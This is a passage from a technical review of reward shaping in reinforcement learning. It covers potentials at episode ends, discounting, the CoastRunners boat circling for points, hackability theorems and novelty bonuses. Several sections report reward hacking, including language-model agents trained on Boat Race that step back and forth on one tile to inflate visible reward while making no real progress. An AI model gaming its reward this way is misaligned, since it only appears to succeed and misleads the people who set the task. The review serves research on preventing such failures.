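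The cause is the last term in the cancelling sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the state in which the episode stops after N steps. The agent's actions determine s_N, so this term adds a bonus for ending in states with high potential. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the bonus, and the two options in the example are again worth 100 and 0.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but he later found that this only moves the problem back by one step. If the path to the worthless ending passes through a state with a potential of 1,000, the agent keeps the shaping reward for entering that state. The final step has to take that reward back by subtracting the state's potential. In the lava case the potentials are negative, so the same subtraction produces the reward for dying, which therefore cannot simply be deleted.

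The problem also arises when several agents learn together. In a two-player coordination game with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10, a large enough potential on the worst outcome makes it a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Ng and colleagues' paper did not settle how to treat the ends of episodes, and Bahrpeyma describes the requirement that the potential be zero there as a later addition to their theorem. He also points out that a network that learns the potential won't necessarily output zero at those points unless the designer enforces it.

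Some designers knowingly drop the condition that potentials be zero where episodes end. Under that condition, if the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the endings, giving up the strict guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed. This may be worthwhile when reaching a state near the goal really is a sign of progress, but the designer then relies on the potential being right.

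### Time limits

A time limit can stop an episode in any state, including those that don't end the task. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then depends on where the agent was when time ran out. Grześ sets the potential to zero for whichever state comes last in that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the usual potential at the time limit. With 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover potential is multiplied by about 0.04, so it can shift a return by at most 4% of the largest potential. This would not be safe with a short limit, because after 50 steps the factor is still about 0.61.

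The right treatment depends on what the learner does at the cut-off. Many algorithms add an estimate of the return the episode would have earned had it continued. Shaping lowers the true value of that continuation by Φ(s_N), so an accurate estimate cancels the leftover exactly, and the designer should leave the potential unchanged. If the learner treats the cut-off as a real ending with no further return, the potential there has to be zero.

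### Leaving out the discount

In the three-state example, leaving γ out of the shaping formula while keeping it in the return rewarded the agent for looping. In general, apart from a term for the starting potential, the omission adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for each step the agent spends in a state with potential Φ, discounted according to when the step occurs. When potentials are negative, this penalizes the agent for each step it stays alive.

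Suppose the goal is 200 steps away and worth 1, there is lava next to the start, and the potential rises evenly from −1 to 0 along the route. Without γ in the formula, each forward step earns 1/200. Discounted at 0.99, these rewards total about 0.43 and the goal adds about 0.14, which makes 0.57. Stepping into the lava at the start earns 1 immediately, so that is the optimal policy. With γ in the formula, both routes receive a shaping total of exactly 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1.14 and stepping into the lava is worth 1. Learning could correct the deaths in the navigation study, but here training would keep reinforcing them.

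Grześ notes that a bonus without the discount factor γ could still be safe if the designer tuned it to the environment's transition probabilities, but potential-based shaping was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary. Some current automated work omits γ. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model generated the rewards and was not required to include γ, so the paper claims no guarantee for them.

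### Adding a constant to the potential

Even with γ included, a negative potential gives an agent a small reward for standing still, as it did for the agent waiting 10 metres from its goal. In the navigation study, an agent standing still at a potential of −1 receives 0.01 per step. This gives no advantage in the discounted return, but without discounting it adds up to about 3.24 over a full 324-step episode.

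This seemed to explain a strange failure on SimpleCrossing. With the 5×5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and looped until time ran out, although every unshaped run learned it. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while those that reached the goal collected only about 2.1.

To test whether the small reward for standing still explained the failures, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every potential except those of the endings, which turns that reward into a small penalty. In theory the shift is irrelevant, since it lowers the return of every completed episode by the same amount. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole cause. A drawback of the shift is that it takes 1 off the reward for the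 step into the goal, which for a 20-step success falls from about 1.03 to 0.03. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs were still succeeding less than 5% of the time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped returns from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards interferes, but they tested neither.

Adding a constant to all the potentials can also help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why this matters for a learner that estimates the return from each action. Suppose all the estimates start at the same value Q₀. The first time the learner tries an action, it compares the reward plus γQ₀ with Q₀, so it raises the estimate only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is 1 and γ is 0.95, that threshold is 0.05, so the learner lowers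 its estimate for a good move that earns 0.03 and then avoids the move. Lowering all the potentials by 1 adds 0.05 to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode, so the same move earns 0.08 and its estimate rises.

In the grid experiments, the potential ranked the cells perfectly by distance to the goal. Even so, when the only task reward was for reaching the goal, the agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant added to the potential matched their initial value estimates. Wiewiora's equivalence makes this less surprising, since adding a constant to the potentials acts like adding a constant to the initial estimates. The exception is terminal states, where the potential must stay at zero, so the constant appears as one large reward or penalty.

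That exception caused trouble when each step on the grid carried a penalty of 1. Offsetting this penalty requires lowering the potentials by about 20, which adds about 20 to the reward for whichever step ends the episode. Müller and Kudenko applied Grześ's rule at the time limit, so running out of time also earned the extra reward. In some runs, the agent got stuck moving in and out of a cell where the time limit had stopped an earlier episode. Agents either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within the training budget.

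Müller and Kudenko then repeated the test with DQN, an algorithm in which a deep network produces the estimates, on two standard control problems with γ at 0.99:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step costs 1. Lowering the potentials by 100 cancels the step cost, and this produced the best policies. Apart from that setting, only the unshifted potential solved the task reliably.
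- In Cart Pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each step until it fails. Lowering the potentials at all reduced performance to almost nothing, while leaving them alone or raising them led to faster learning than no shaping.

The lava mechanism would explain why the same change helped in one task and ruined the other. Lowering the potentials by 100 adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the last one. An agent that ends the episode now receives the extra 100 at once, and one that carries on forever receives an extra 1 per step, which is also worth 100 after discounting. The two are equal, as the theorem implies, but an agent discovers the immediate reward of 100 long before it has learned the value of the steady one. In Mountain Car, apart from timeouts, the episode ends at the goal, so the final reward draws the agent to the right place, whereas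 in Cart Pole the episode ends when the pole falls, so the same reward encourages the agent to let it fall.

### What the theorem leaves to the algorithm

If the potential is fixed and is zero at terminal states, and the shaping formula and the return use the same γ, the theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. Bahrpeyma calls this a result about safety, in the sense that the task's solution stays the same, and notes that it doesn't establish that shaping helps. It also doesn't make training safe in the everyday sense. An agent may die hundreds of times before it learns a policy that never dies, which matters far more for a physical robot than on a grid.

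A designer can address this by choosing potentials whose side effects favour reaching the goal over other endings. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained a potential from a vision-language model's judgements about which of two images was closer to the goal. They kept it between 0 and 0.9 and set it to zero at the endings, with a goal reward of 1. The step into the goal then always earns at least 0.1, while a step into any other ending makes the agent lose whatever potential it had built up, the opposite of what happened with the lava.

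They argue that inaccurate judgements can only reduce the gain in learning speed, without risking a worse policy. That holds if training continues until the agent finds the optimal policy. The SimpleCrossing runs that never learned had a perfectly accurate map of distances and a correct formula, but after the fixed 3 million training steps their policy was worse than that of agents trained without shaping.

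## A racing boat that collected targets instead of finishing

A potential-based bonus preserves whatever the task reward makes optimal, including behaviour that nobody wanted. The best-known example of a task reward that makes such behaviour optimal comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on it and described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

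Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

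DeepMind (2020) instead treats finishing the race as the task and the points for targets as a shaping reward, which changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. On that reading, the boat's reward had the same flaw as the reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, and the designer could fix it by making the bonus potential-based. However, OpenAI's own account describes the score as the reward and mentions no separate reward for finishing. Without a sound task reward underneath, making the points potential-based would not have helped.

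### Why shaping leaves the boat in the lagoon

Suppose a boat can either circle in a lagoon, collecting 10 points every 5 steps, or finish the course after 50 steps for 100 points. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward received after n steps counts for 0.99ⁿ of its value. Circling forever is then worth 10 × 0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99⁵), or about 194, while finishing is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5.

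We can now add potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises from −50 at the start to 0 at the finish. As in the earlier examples, the shaping rewards add up to the same total on every path. Here the total is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, because the first reward comes after one step. Circling is now worth 243.5 and finishing 110.0. A different potential would shift both values by the same amount, so circling would always stay about 133.5 ahead.

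Raising the prize for finishing above about 321 points would make finishing worth more than circling here. That threshold depends on the discount factor γ, and is nearly 2,100 points when γ is 0.999. Changing γ alone does not help, because circling is worth more than a 100-point finish for every γ between 0 and 1.

To get the boat out of the lagoon, the designer has to change how the reward ranks the two policies. The table compares three ways to do this in the same invented race. The lagoon has three targets, and the boat hits one every 5 steps. It can leave after any hit, and then needs 50 more steps to finish.

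| Reward | Circle forever | Finish directly | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 194 | 60.5 | Circle forever |
| Original points plus potential-based shaping | 243.5 | 110.0 | Circle forever |
| Each target pays once | 27.2 | 60.5 | Hit three targets, then finish (79.2) |
| Net progress replaces all points | 0 | 59.9 | Finish directly |
| Target points capped at 50 | 43.1 | 60.5 | Hit five targets, then finish (90.2) |

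### Paying for each target once

If each target gives points only once, the boat can collect at most 30 points in the lagoon before discounting, and after the third hit it can earn more only by finishing. This removes the incentive to repeat but leaves an incentive to detour, since the boat gains 27.2 by hitting the three targets and loses only about 8.5 by finishing 15 steps later. In a game like CoastRunners, where the points come from targets along the route, the boat might also complete most of the course just to reach the remaining targets.

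The reward for hitting a target now depends on whether the boat has hit it before, so the state has to include a record of past hits. Otherwise the same action in the same state would earn 10 points on one lap and nothing on the next, and the agent could not tell which to expect. Ng and colleagues dealt with this in their flag problem by adding the collected flags to the state. The number of possible records doubles with each added target, so three targets give eight and twenty give more than a million.

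*When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives some evidence on how one-time and repeated bonuses work in practice. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote reward functions as short Python programs, and agents trained on them with PPO. Each program had a memory that was erased between episodes, so it could reward a milestone only once per episode. The agent saw only a 7×7 patch of cells and not this memory, so it might have been unable to tell whether a bonus was still available.

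The DoorKey-8×8 task requires the agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated program gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Before discounting, fifty such steps add up to 1 point, the maximum MiniGrid reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. According to the study, bonuses given at every step can favour long episodes and delay finishing. One-time milestone bonuses avoid this accumulation, but they can still change which route the agent prefers.

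The study also follows one reward program through several revisions. The first version gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The success rate after a 500-episode trial was 29%. The language model then replaced the repeated bonus with one for progress across the grid, and success in the next trial rose to 67%. The final version kept the one-time milestone rewards, had no repeated bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still too long. Its success rate reached 99% after a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

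These figures do not isolate the effect of giving the reward only once, because the language model changed several things in each revision and the last run was much longer. A comparison across ten runs on KeyCorridor, a related task, is more informative. When the researchers gave the language model only the training results and asked for a better program, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time. When they also gave it a list of common mistakes, the first of which was adding per-step bonuses, the success rate was 70.7%. The list also warned about misread action codes and bonuses that were too small, so the improvement can't be credited to the warning against repeated bonuses alone.

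Detecting the problem automatically was harder. The researchers flagged a program for possible reward hacking when agents earned an average reward above 0.5 but succeeded less than 20% of the time. Agents that are still learning can also meet these criteria. In a test with only three runs per condition, removing the flag raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite working programs.

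### Paying for net progress

The designer could instead discard the points for targets and reward progress along the course, subtracting the same amount when the boat goes backwards. If the designer keeps the points and adds the progress reward in potential-based form, with a potential of zero at the finish, it becomes another shaping bonus and the boat stays in the lagoon.

Suppose the potential in the invented race rises from 0 at the start to 100 at the finish, and the reward at each step is γ times the new potential minus the old one. Circling forever then earns a total of 0, while finishing earns 59.9, the same as a single prize of 99 points at the end. The designer must leave the potential at 100 at the finish, because setting it to zero, as is correct for a shaping bonus, would here remove the entire reward for finishing.

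Leaving out the discount factor gives circling a small net reward, as it did in the three-state example. If the designer gives 2 points for each unit gained and subtracts 2 for each unit lost, a boat that goes three units forward and three back forever earns about 3 points, far less than it earns by finishing.

Boat Race is a test environment in which measuring net progress can distinguish behaviours that awarding points for targets can't. It belongs to AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small test problems, and *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes its rules. The agent moves around a square track with four arrow tiles that point clockwise. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. A score hidden from the agent goes up for each clockwise move and down for each anticlockwise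 move.

The track has eight cells, with an arrow on every second one. An agent that completes laps earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, and an agent that steps on and off a single arrow tile earns the same sequence. The visible reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer laps at any discount factor. The hidden score differs between the two behaviours, because stepping back and forth leaves it at zero.

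Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version of this task. Models of every size learned to step back and forth on one tile. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although the researchers had to stop the 14-billion-parameter run before it fully converged. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. It averaged 48.4 on the hidden score, but its visible reward of 24.1 was barely higher than that of the models going back and forth.

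Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found the small loop at once and never tried a full lap. An extra reward for varied output made no difference at first, and made the models incoherent when they increased it. But better exploration might not have been enough, since a model that did try a lap would have gained almost nothing by it. Which behaviour an agent learns may then depend on the details of training. In the Hessian study, ten small networks trained on the same rewards all learned to complete laps.

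To reward net progress, the designer has to know the boat's position along the course before and after each step. On a closed circuit, the state also needs a lap count. If the state records only the position within a lap, a boat that reverses over the starting line may appear to have jumped almost a full lap ahead.

Another version rewards the boat only when it gets further than ever before, so the state has to record its furthest position. The language model in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tried such a bonus for reaching a new furthest column of the grid. The final program gave no reward for this progress and used it only to tell that the agent wasn't stuck. Rewarding it can mislead an agent in a task like DoorKey, where the agent may have to go back for the key before it can go forward.

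A reward for net progress also depends on how the designer measures progress. If the program uses the nearest point on the course, the boat may gain by cutting across land or water that the designer meant it to go around. The measure also ignores fires and collisions, so a burning boat earns as much as an undamaged one that finishes at the same time.

### Capping the total

A cap lets the boat earn points from the same target repeatedly until its total reaches a fixed limit. The state needs to include only the running total, which is simpler than a record of every target. Without the running total, the agent could not tell a first hit that earns points from a tenth hit that earns nothing because the boat has reached the cap.

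The cap limits how much the boat can gain from circling, but the boat still scores more by circling until it reaches the cap. With a cap of 50 points, the best policy in the invented race is to hit five targets and then finish, 25 steps late. Lowering the cap to 10 shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because the boat gains about 9.5 points from one hit and loses only about 3 by finishing later.

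If the cap also covers the targets on the course, the boat can reach the cap by hitting only the targets in the lagoon, and then has no reason to hit the others. If there is also no prize for finishing, as in OpenAI's account, nothing the boat does after reaching the cap affects its return. A cap therefore works best when the agent can still earn another reward after reaching it. Caps on the scores of learned preference models, discussed later, have the same problem.

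### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In the invented race, rewarding net progress is the only repair that makes finishing directly the best policy. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues on unhackable proxies helps explain why an agent can still exploit the other repairs.

Two rewards are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The same two rewards can be hackable over one set of policies and unhackable over another. Suppose the true reward in the boat race is 100 points for finishing. Hitting five lagoon targets first raises the capped return from 60.5 to 90.2 but lowers the true return from 60.5 to 47.1, so the capped reward is hackable with respect to the true reward. The reward that gives points for each target only once is hackable for the same reason.

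Over all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are an unhackable pair under the theorem only in two trivial cases: they rank every policy identically, or one of them is constant. The discounted form of net progress is unhackable and safe to maximise only because it gives every policy the same rank as the true reward, which is a prize for finishing.

In the simplest version of the proof, the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. An unhackable pair of rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. By varying the probability p of choosing the best policy over the worst, the agent can get any return in between, and its return under each reward rises steadily with p.

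Suppose a third policy has the same proxy return as a mixture with p = 0.7 but the same true return as a mixture with p = 0.4. A mixture with p = 0.55 then has a lower proxy return than the third policy but a higher true return, so the pair is hackable. To rule this out, the two values of p must be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Most reinforcement learning uses policies that depend only on the current state, so the agent cannot toss a coin once and remember the result. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin at every step wanders left and right, whereas one that tosses it once picks a direction and keeps to it. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues rely instead on the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with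 later visits discounted.

If a policy gives every action some chance of being chosen, small changes to it can shift the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. Suppose two returns are linear in those counts. If every small shift raises both, lowers both or leaves both unchanged, they rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some shift raises one return and lowers the other.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result without relying on linearity. It compares the directions of policy change that raise each return fastest. If these directions always match, the two returns rank policies the same way. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

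The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best return, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in each state. Both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

### Restricting the policies

The theorem does not apply when there are only finitely many policies to compare, such as those that never act at random. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more rooms always has a higher true value. Raising the kitchen's true value to 3 makes the proxy hackable, because it still scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their combined true value is only 2.5.

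They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies in general. They change the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies have equal returns under the changed reward, which has not reversed the order of any pair. This fails with a continuous range of policies, because even the smallest change reverses the order of some pair.

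*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this second theorem is missing a condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes between them ranks them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way, so no intermediate proxy exists. The condition is easy to meet and doesn't affect the main conclusion.

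A guarantee for a restricted set of policies can be very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the one that is best under the proxy and a reference policy. If the first has a higher proxy return than the second, its true return is not lower. This is useful for judging the final result of training, but it doesn't cover the policies along the way.

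An unhackable reward can also give a useful policy and a useless one the same return. In Boat Race, completing laps and stepping back and forth earn the same visible return. If those were the only two policies, the visible reward would count as unhackable, but the trained language models stepped back and forth.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy will perform well or badly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability treats two very different mistakes alike. If a dishwashing robot's reward ranks a policy that solves climate change too low, this hardly matters, because the robot is unlikely to find that policy. Ranking a harmful policy too high matters much more, because training may lead the agent to it.

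They conclude that designers should limit the available policies, limit how hard training maximises the reward, or use methods that don't maximise a reward at all. OpenAI had suggested some methods of the last kind in 2016, including training an agent to imitate human players. Such an agent would probably finish the race, because nearly all human players try to. Clark and Amodei also thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but they did not report testing this.

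Their third suggestion was to train an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a common-sense reward for a new one. That reward would be another proxy. They warned that an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might also treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are much higher.

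## Bonuses for novelty that distract from the task

In many tasks, designers don't know in advance what progress looks like, so they reward the agent for reaching states that it has rarely visited or cannot yet predict. Researchers call these bonuses intrinsic motivation because they depend on the agent's own experience and not on the task. The bonuses can help an agent explore a maze or a video game, but the agent can also collect them without doing the task.

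### An agent in front of a television

The simplest novelty bonus is based on how often the agent has visited a state. The agent earns α the first time it enters a state, α/2 the second time, α/3 the third time and so on, where α sets the size of the bonus. Counting is impractical when the agent sees camera images, since it may never see exactly the same image twice. A common alternative is to train a second network to predict what the agent will see next and use the network's error as the bonus. The error falls as the agent spends more time in a place, which encourages it to move on.

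A bonus for prediction errors fails if the agent finds something that no network can learn to predict. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television showing random images in a simulated maze. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, write that the agent became "addicted" to watching it. They add that Whidden ran into the same problem by accident in 2023 when training an agent to play Pokémon, because the bushes in the game are visually noisy. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions may instead sit in front of a blank wall.

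A very small novelty bonus is enough to distract an agent from its task. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 20 steps away, a television is next to the start, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking to the goal is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Watching forever with a constant bonus of b per step is worth 100b, so watching is the better choice whenever b exceeds about 0.008.

If the bonus shrinks to b/n on the nth step, watching forever is worth only about 4.65b, and b would have to exceed 0.18 to keep the agent there for good. With a smaller b, the agent may still linger. Each extra step delays the goal and lowers the value of reaching it by about 1% of 0.83, so with b at 0.1 the best policy is to watch for 12 steps and then leave. If the counts carry over between episodes, this delay disappears during training. If the program resets them at the start of each episode, the agent does best to waste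 those 12 steps every time. The choice of what to count also matters. A program that counts positions will soon treat the television as familiar, but if it counts images, every new picture will be a new state.

Designers can reduce the weight of the bonus until it stops distracting the agent. Forbes and colleagues note that this may make the bonus less useful for exploration, and that it doesn't in general guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

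### Potentials that change during training

The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential, but novelty needs one that changes. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that depend on time, using the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′.

When the agent enters a state, it earns γ times the state's potential at that moment. For the cancellation to work, the program must subtract that same potential value when the agent leaves, even if the state's potential has changed since.

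Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a new state B has a potential of 1, which falls to 0.5 once the agent has visited it. The agent earns 0.9 × 1 for entering B, less the potential of the state it came from. On the next step the program should subtract B's original potential of 1, which after discounting cancels the 0.9. If it uses B's current potential instead, it subtracts only 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, and the agent keeps the other 0.45. Novelty falls with every visit, so this mistake would repeatedly reward the agent for wandering.

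Devlin and Kudenko also showed that these bonuses leave the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer applies, because starting estimates cannot reproduce a potential that keeps changing. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the 2012 proof does not cover episodic tasks, where the potential at the end of an episode needs the same care as before.

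### A conversion that kept the original bonus

A designer may find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, claimed to convert any bonus into potential-based form automatically. Their agent learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), alongside its ordinary estimates, and trains it on the negative of the designer's bonus B. Once the agent has learned the table, on average it satisfies

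Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

The agent then receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as its shaping reward, where the first term comes from the newer table and the second from the older one. Rearranging the equation shows that this reward equals B on average.

An agent that could gain by circling for the original bonus now receives the same bonus in another form, so it may still gain by circling. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the potentials cancel and leave only −Φ₀(s, a), the value in the table at the start of training. If the table starts at zero, this term is zero and the ranking of actions does not change.

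Their tests seemed to support this. On a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the designer's bonus was 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this bonus directly fell into loops and got worse over 100 episodes, while agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents with none. The converted bonus matches the original only once the values in the second table have settled, which may be why agents that received it did not fall into loops.

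Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The remainder is −Φ₀ only for the first action of training. When the agent chooses an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ(s, a) is the current value in the table. This remainder differs between actions. Once the table has settled, it equals the expected total of future bonuses, so the agent ranks its actions as it would with the unconverted bonus.

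Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a 2 × 2 grid with a discount factor γ of 0.3, a goal worth 1 and a deliberately bad bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it for 1, or step away for 1, come back and then enter the goal, for a discounted total of 1.09. In 50 runs, agents with the converted bonus did not settle on the optimal policy, even when they were made to explore more. The 2015 tests could not have revealed this because they used only helpful bonuses.

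Adding Φₜ(s, a) back to the agent's estimates before it chooses an action repairs the proof, and in the small grid it restored the optimal policy. But with a helpful bonus, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no bonus. Helpful bonuses make Φₜ more and more negative for the recommended actions, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages those actions.

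Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its main estimates Q from the task reward only and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since the agent trains Φ on the negative of the bonus, −Φ estimates the value of following the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which only the task reward matters. PIES recovered from the bad bonus and sped up learning with good ones, both on the larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. But in the small grid the best C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the designer benefits from knowing how good the advice is before choosing how long the agent should follow it.

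### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, take a different approach, which they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent collects its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program takes them all back. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, and Fₙ is the bonus at step n, the agent receives this amount in place of the last bonus:

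−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Because the agent discounts later rewards, cancelling a bonus of 1 at the start takes a deduction of more than 1 at the end. Dividing the bonus by powers of γ gives the size of that deduction.

In an example episode of four steps, γ is 0.9 and the bonus for the nth visit to a cell is 1/n. The agent enters a new cell, returns to its starting cell, and then enters two more new cells. The last column shows the results when each bonus is taken back after one step instead of at the end of the episode.

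| Step | Bonus kept | Bonuses taken back at the end | Each bonus taken back one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.61 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 1 | −3.10 | −1.11 |
| Discounted total | 2.99 | 0 | 0 |

The final deduction of 3.10 is 1/0.729 + 0.5/0.81 + 1/0.9. An agent that watched a television for the whole episode would collect larger bonuses, but its final deduction would also be larger, and its total would still be 0.

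The agent also cannot gain by changing its behaviour halfway through. After the second step, the deduction for its past bonuses is 1.79 when discounted to the third step, whatever it does next, so it cannot affect which action is best now. If the agent earns another bonus of 1 at the third step, the final deduction grows by 1/0.9, which is exactly 1 when discounted back to that step and cancels the bonus.

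The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on what the agent does later. This holds for bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors, but generally not for "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the agent for being where its future actions will have a large influence. The proof also assumes that the episode ends, because otherwise the program never takes back the bonuses.

Forbes and colleagues generalised the method by letting the designer choose when to take each bonus back. In generalised reward matching (GRM), a number m(t, i) between 0 and 1 gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program subtracts at step t:

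F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i), summing over all steps i up to and including t.

The shares of each bonus that the program subtracts must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and it may not subtract a bonus before the agent has received it. Subtracting everything at the last step gives PBIM. Subtracting every bonus as soon as the agent earns it leaves no bonus at all, which is safe but has no effect. Forbes and colleagues prove that any potential-based bonus that preserves the optimal policy has an equivalent in this form.

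### What the deduction does to learning

Novelty bonuses are nearly always positive, so PBIM gives the agent many small gains and then one large deduction at the end of the episode. The agent may learn at first that the places where episodes end are bad, even though in a task with a goal those are usually the places it should reach. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average recent bonus from each bonus before applying the same deduction at the end.

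The agent trained on DoorKey-8×8, the task with a key, a locked door and a goal, in episodes of up to 640 steps. It earned a bonus of α/n for its nth visit to a position, counting visits with and without the key separately. The counts reset each episode. The table shows the average number of steps the trained agent took to finish (lower is better) and, in brackets, how many million training steps it needed to reach that level.

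| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 35.9 (2.95) | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29) | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Normalised PBIM | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |

In the last column, agents with the plain bonus took 21% longer to finish than those with normalised PBIM. A rough calculation shows why. If the remaining return is about 1 and γ is 0.995, delaying it by one step lowers its value by about 0.005. The bonus of 0.025/n exceeds that loss on the first four visits to a cell, so the agent gains from a one-step detour to it. In the first column, a one-step delay lowers the value by about 0.01, twice the largest possible bonus there, and the plain bonus did little harm.

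The differences within each column are large, but Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel processes, which is little guide to how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

A second test used Cliff Walking, in which the agent must walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The bonus was the prediction error from random network distillation (RND), in which one network is trained to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. This error is less vulnerable to a noisy television than the error in predicting the next image. Even so, over ten runs the bonus distracted the agents, and they did not reach the goal. Agents with unnormalised PBIM also failed, although it provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Agents with normalised PBIM did as well as agents with no bonus. On a longer cliff of 50 cells, they did significantly better than agents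 with no bonus, but no method produced a stable policy within the training time.

### Montezuma's Revenge

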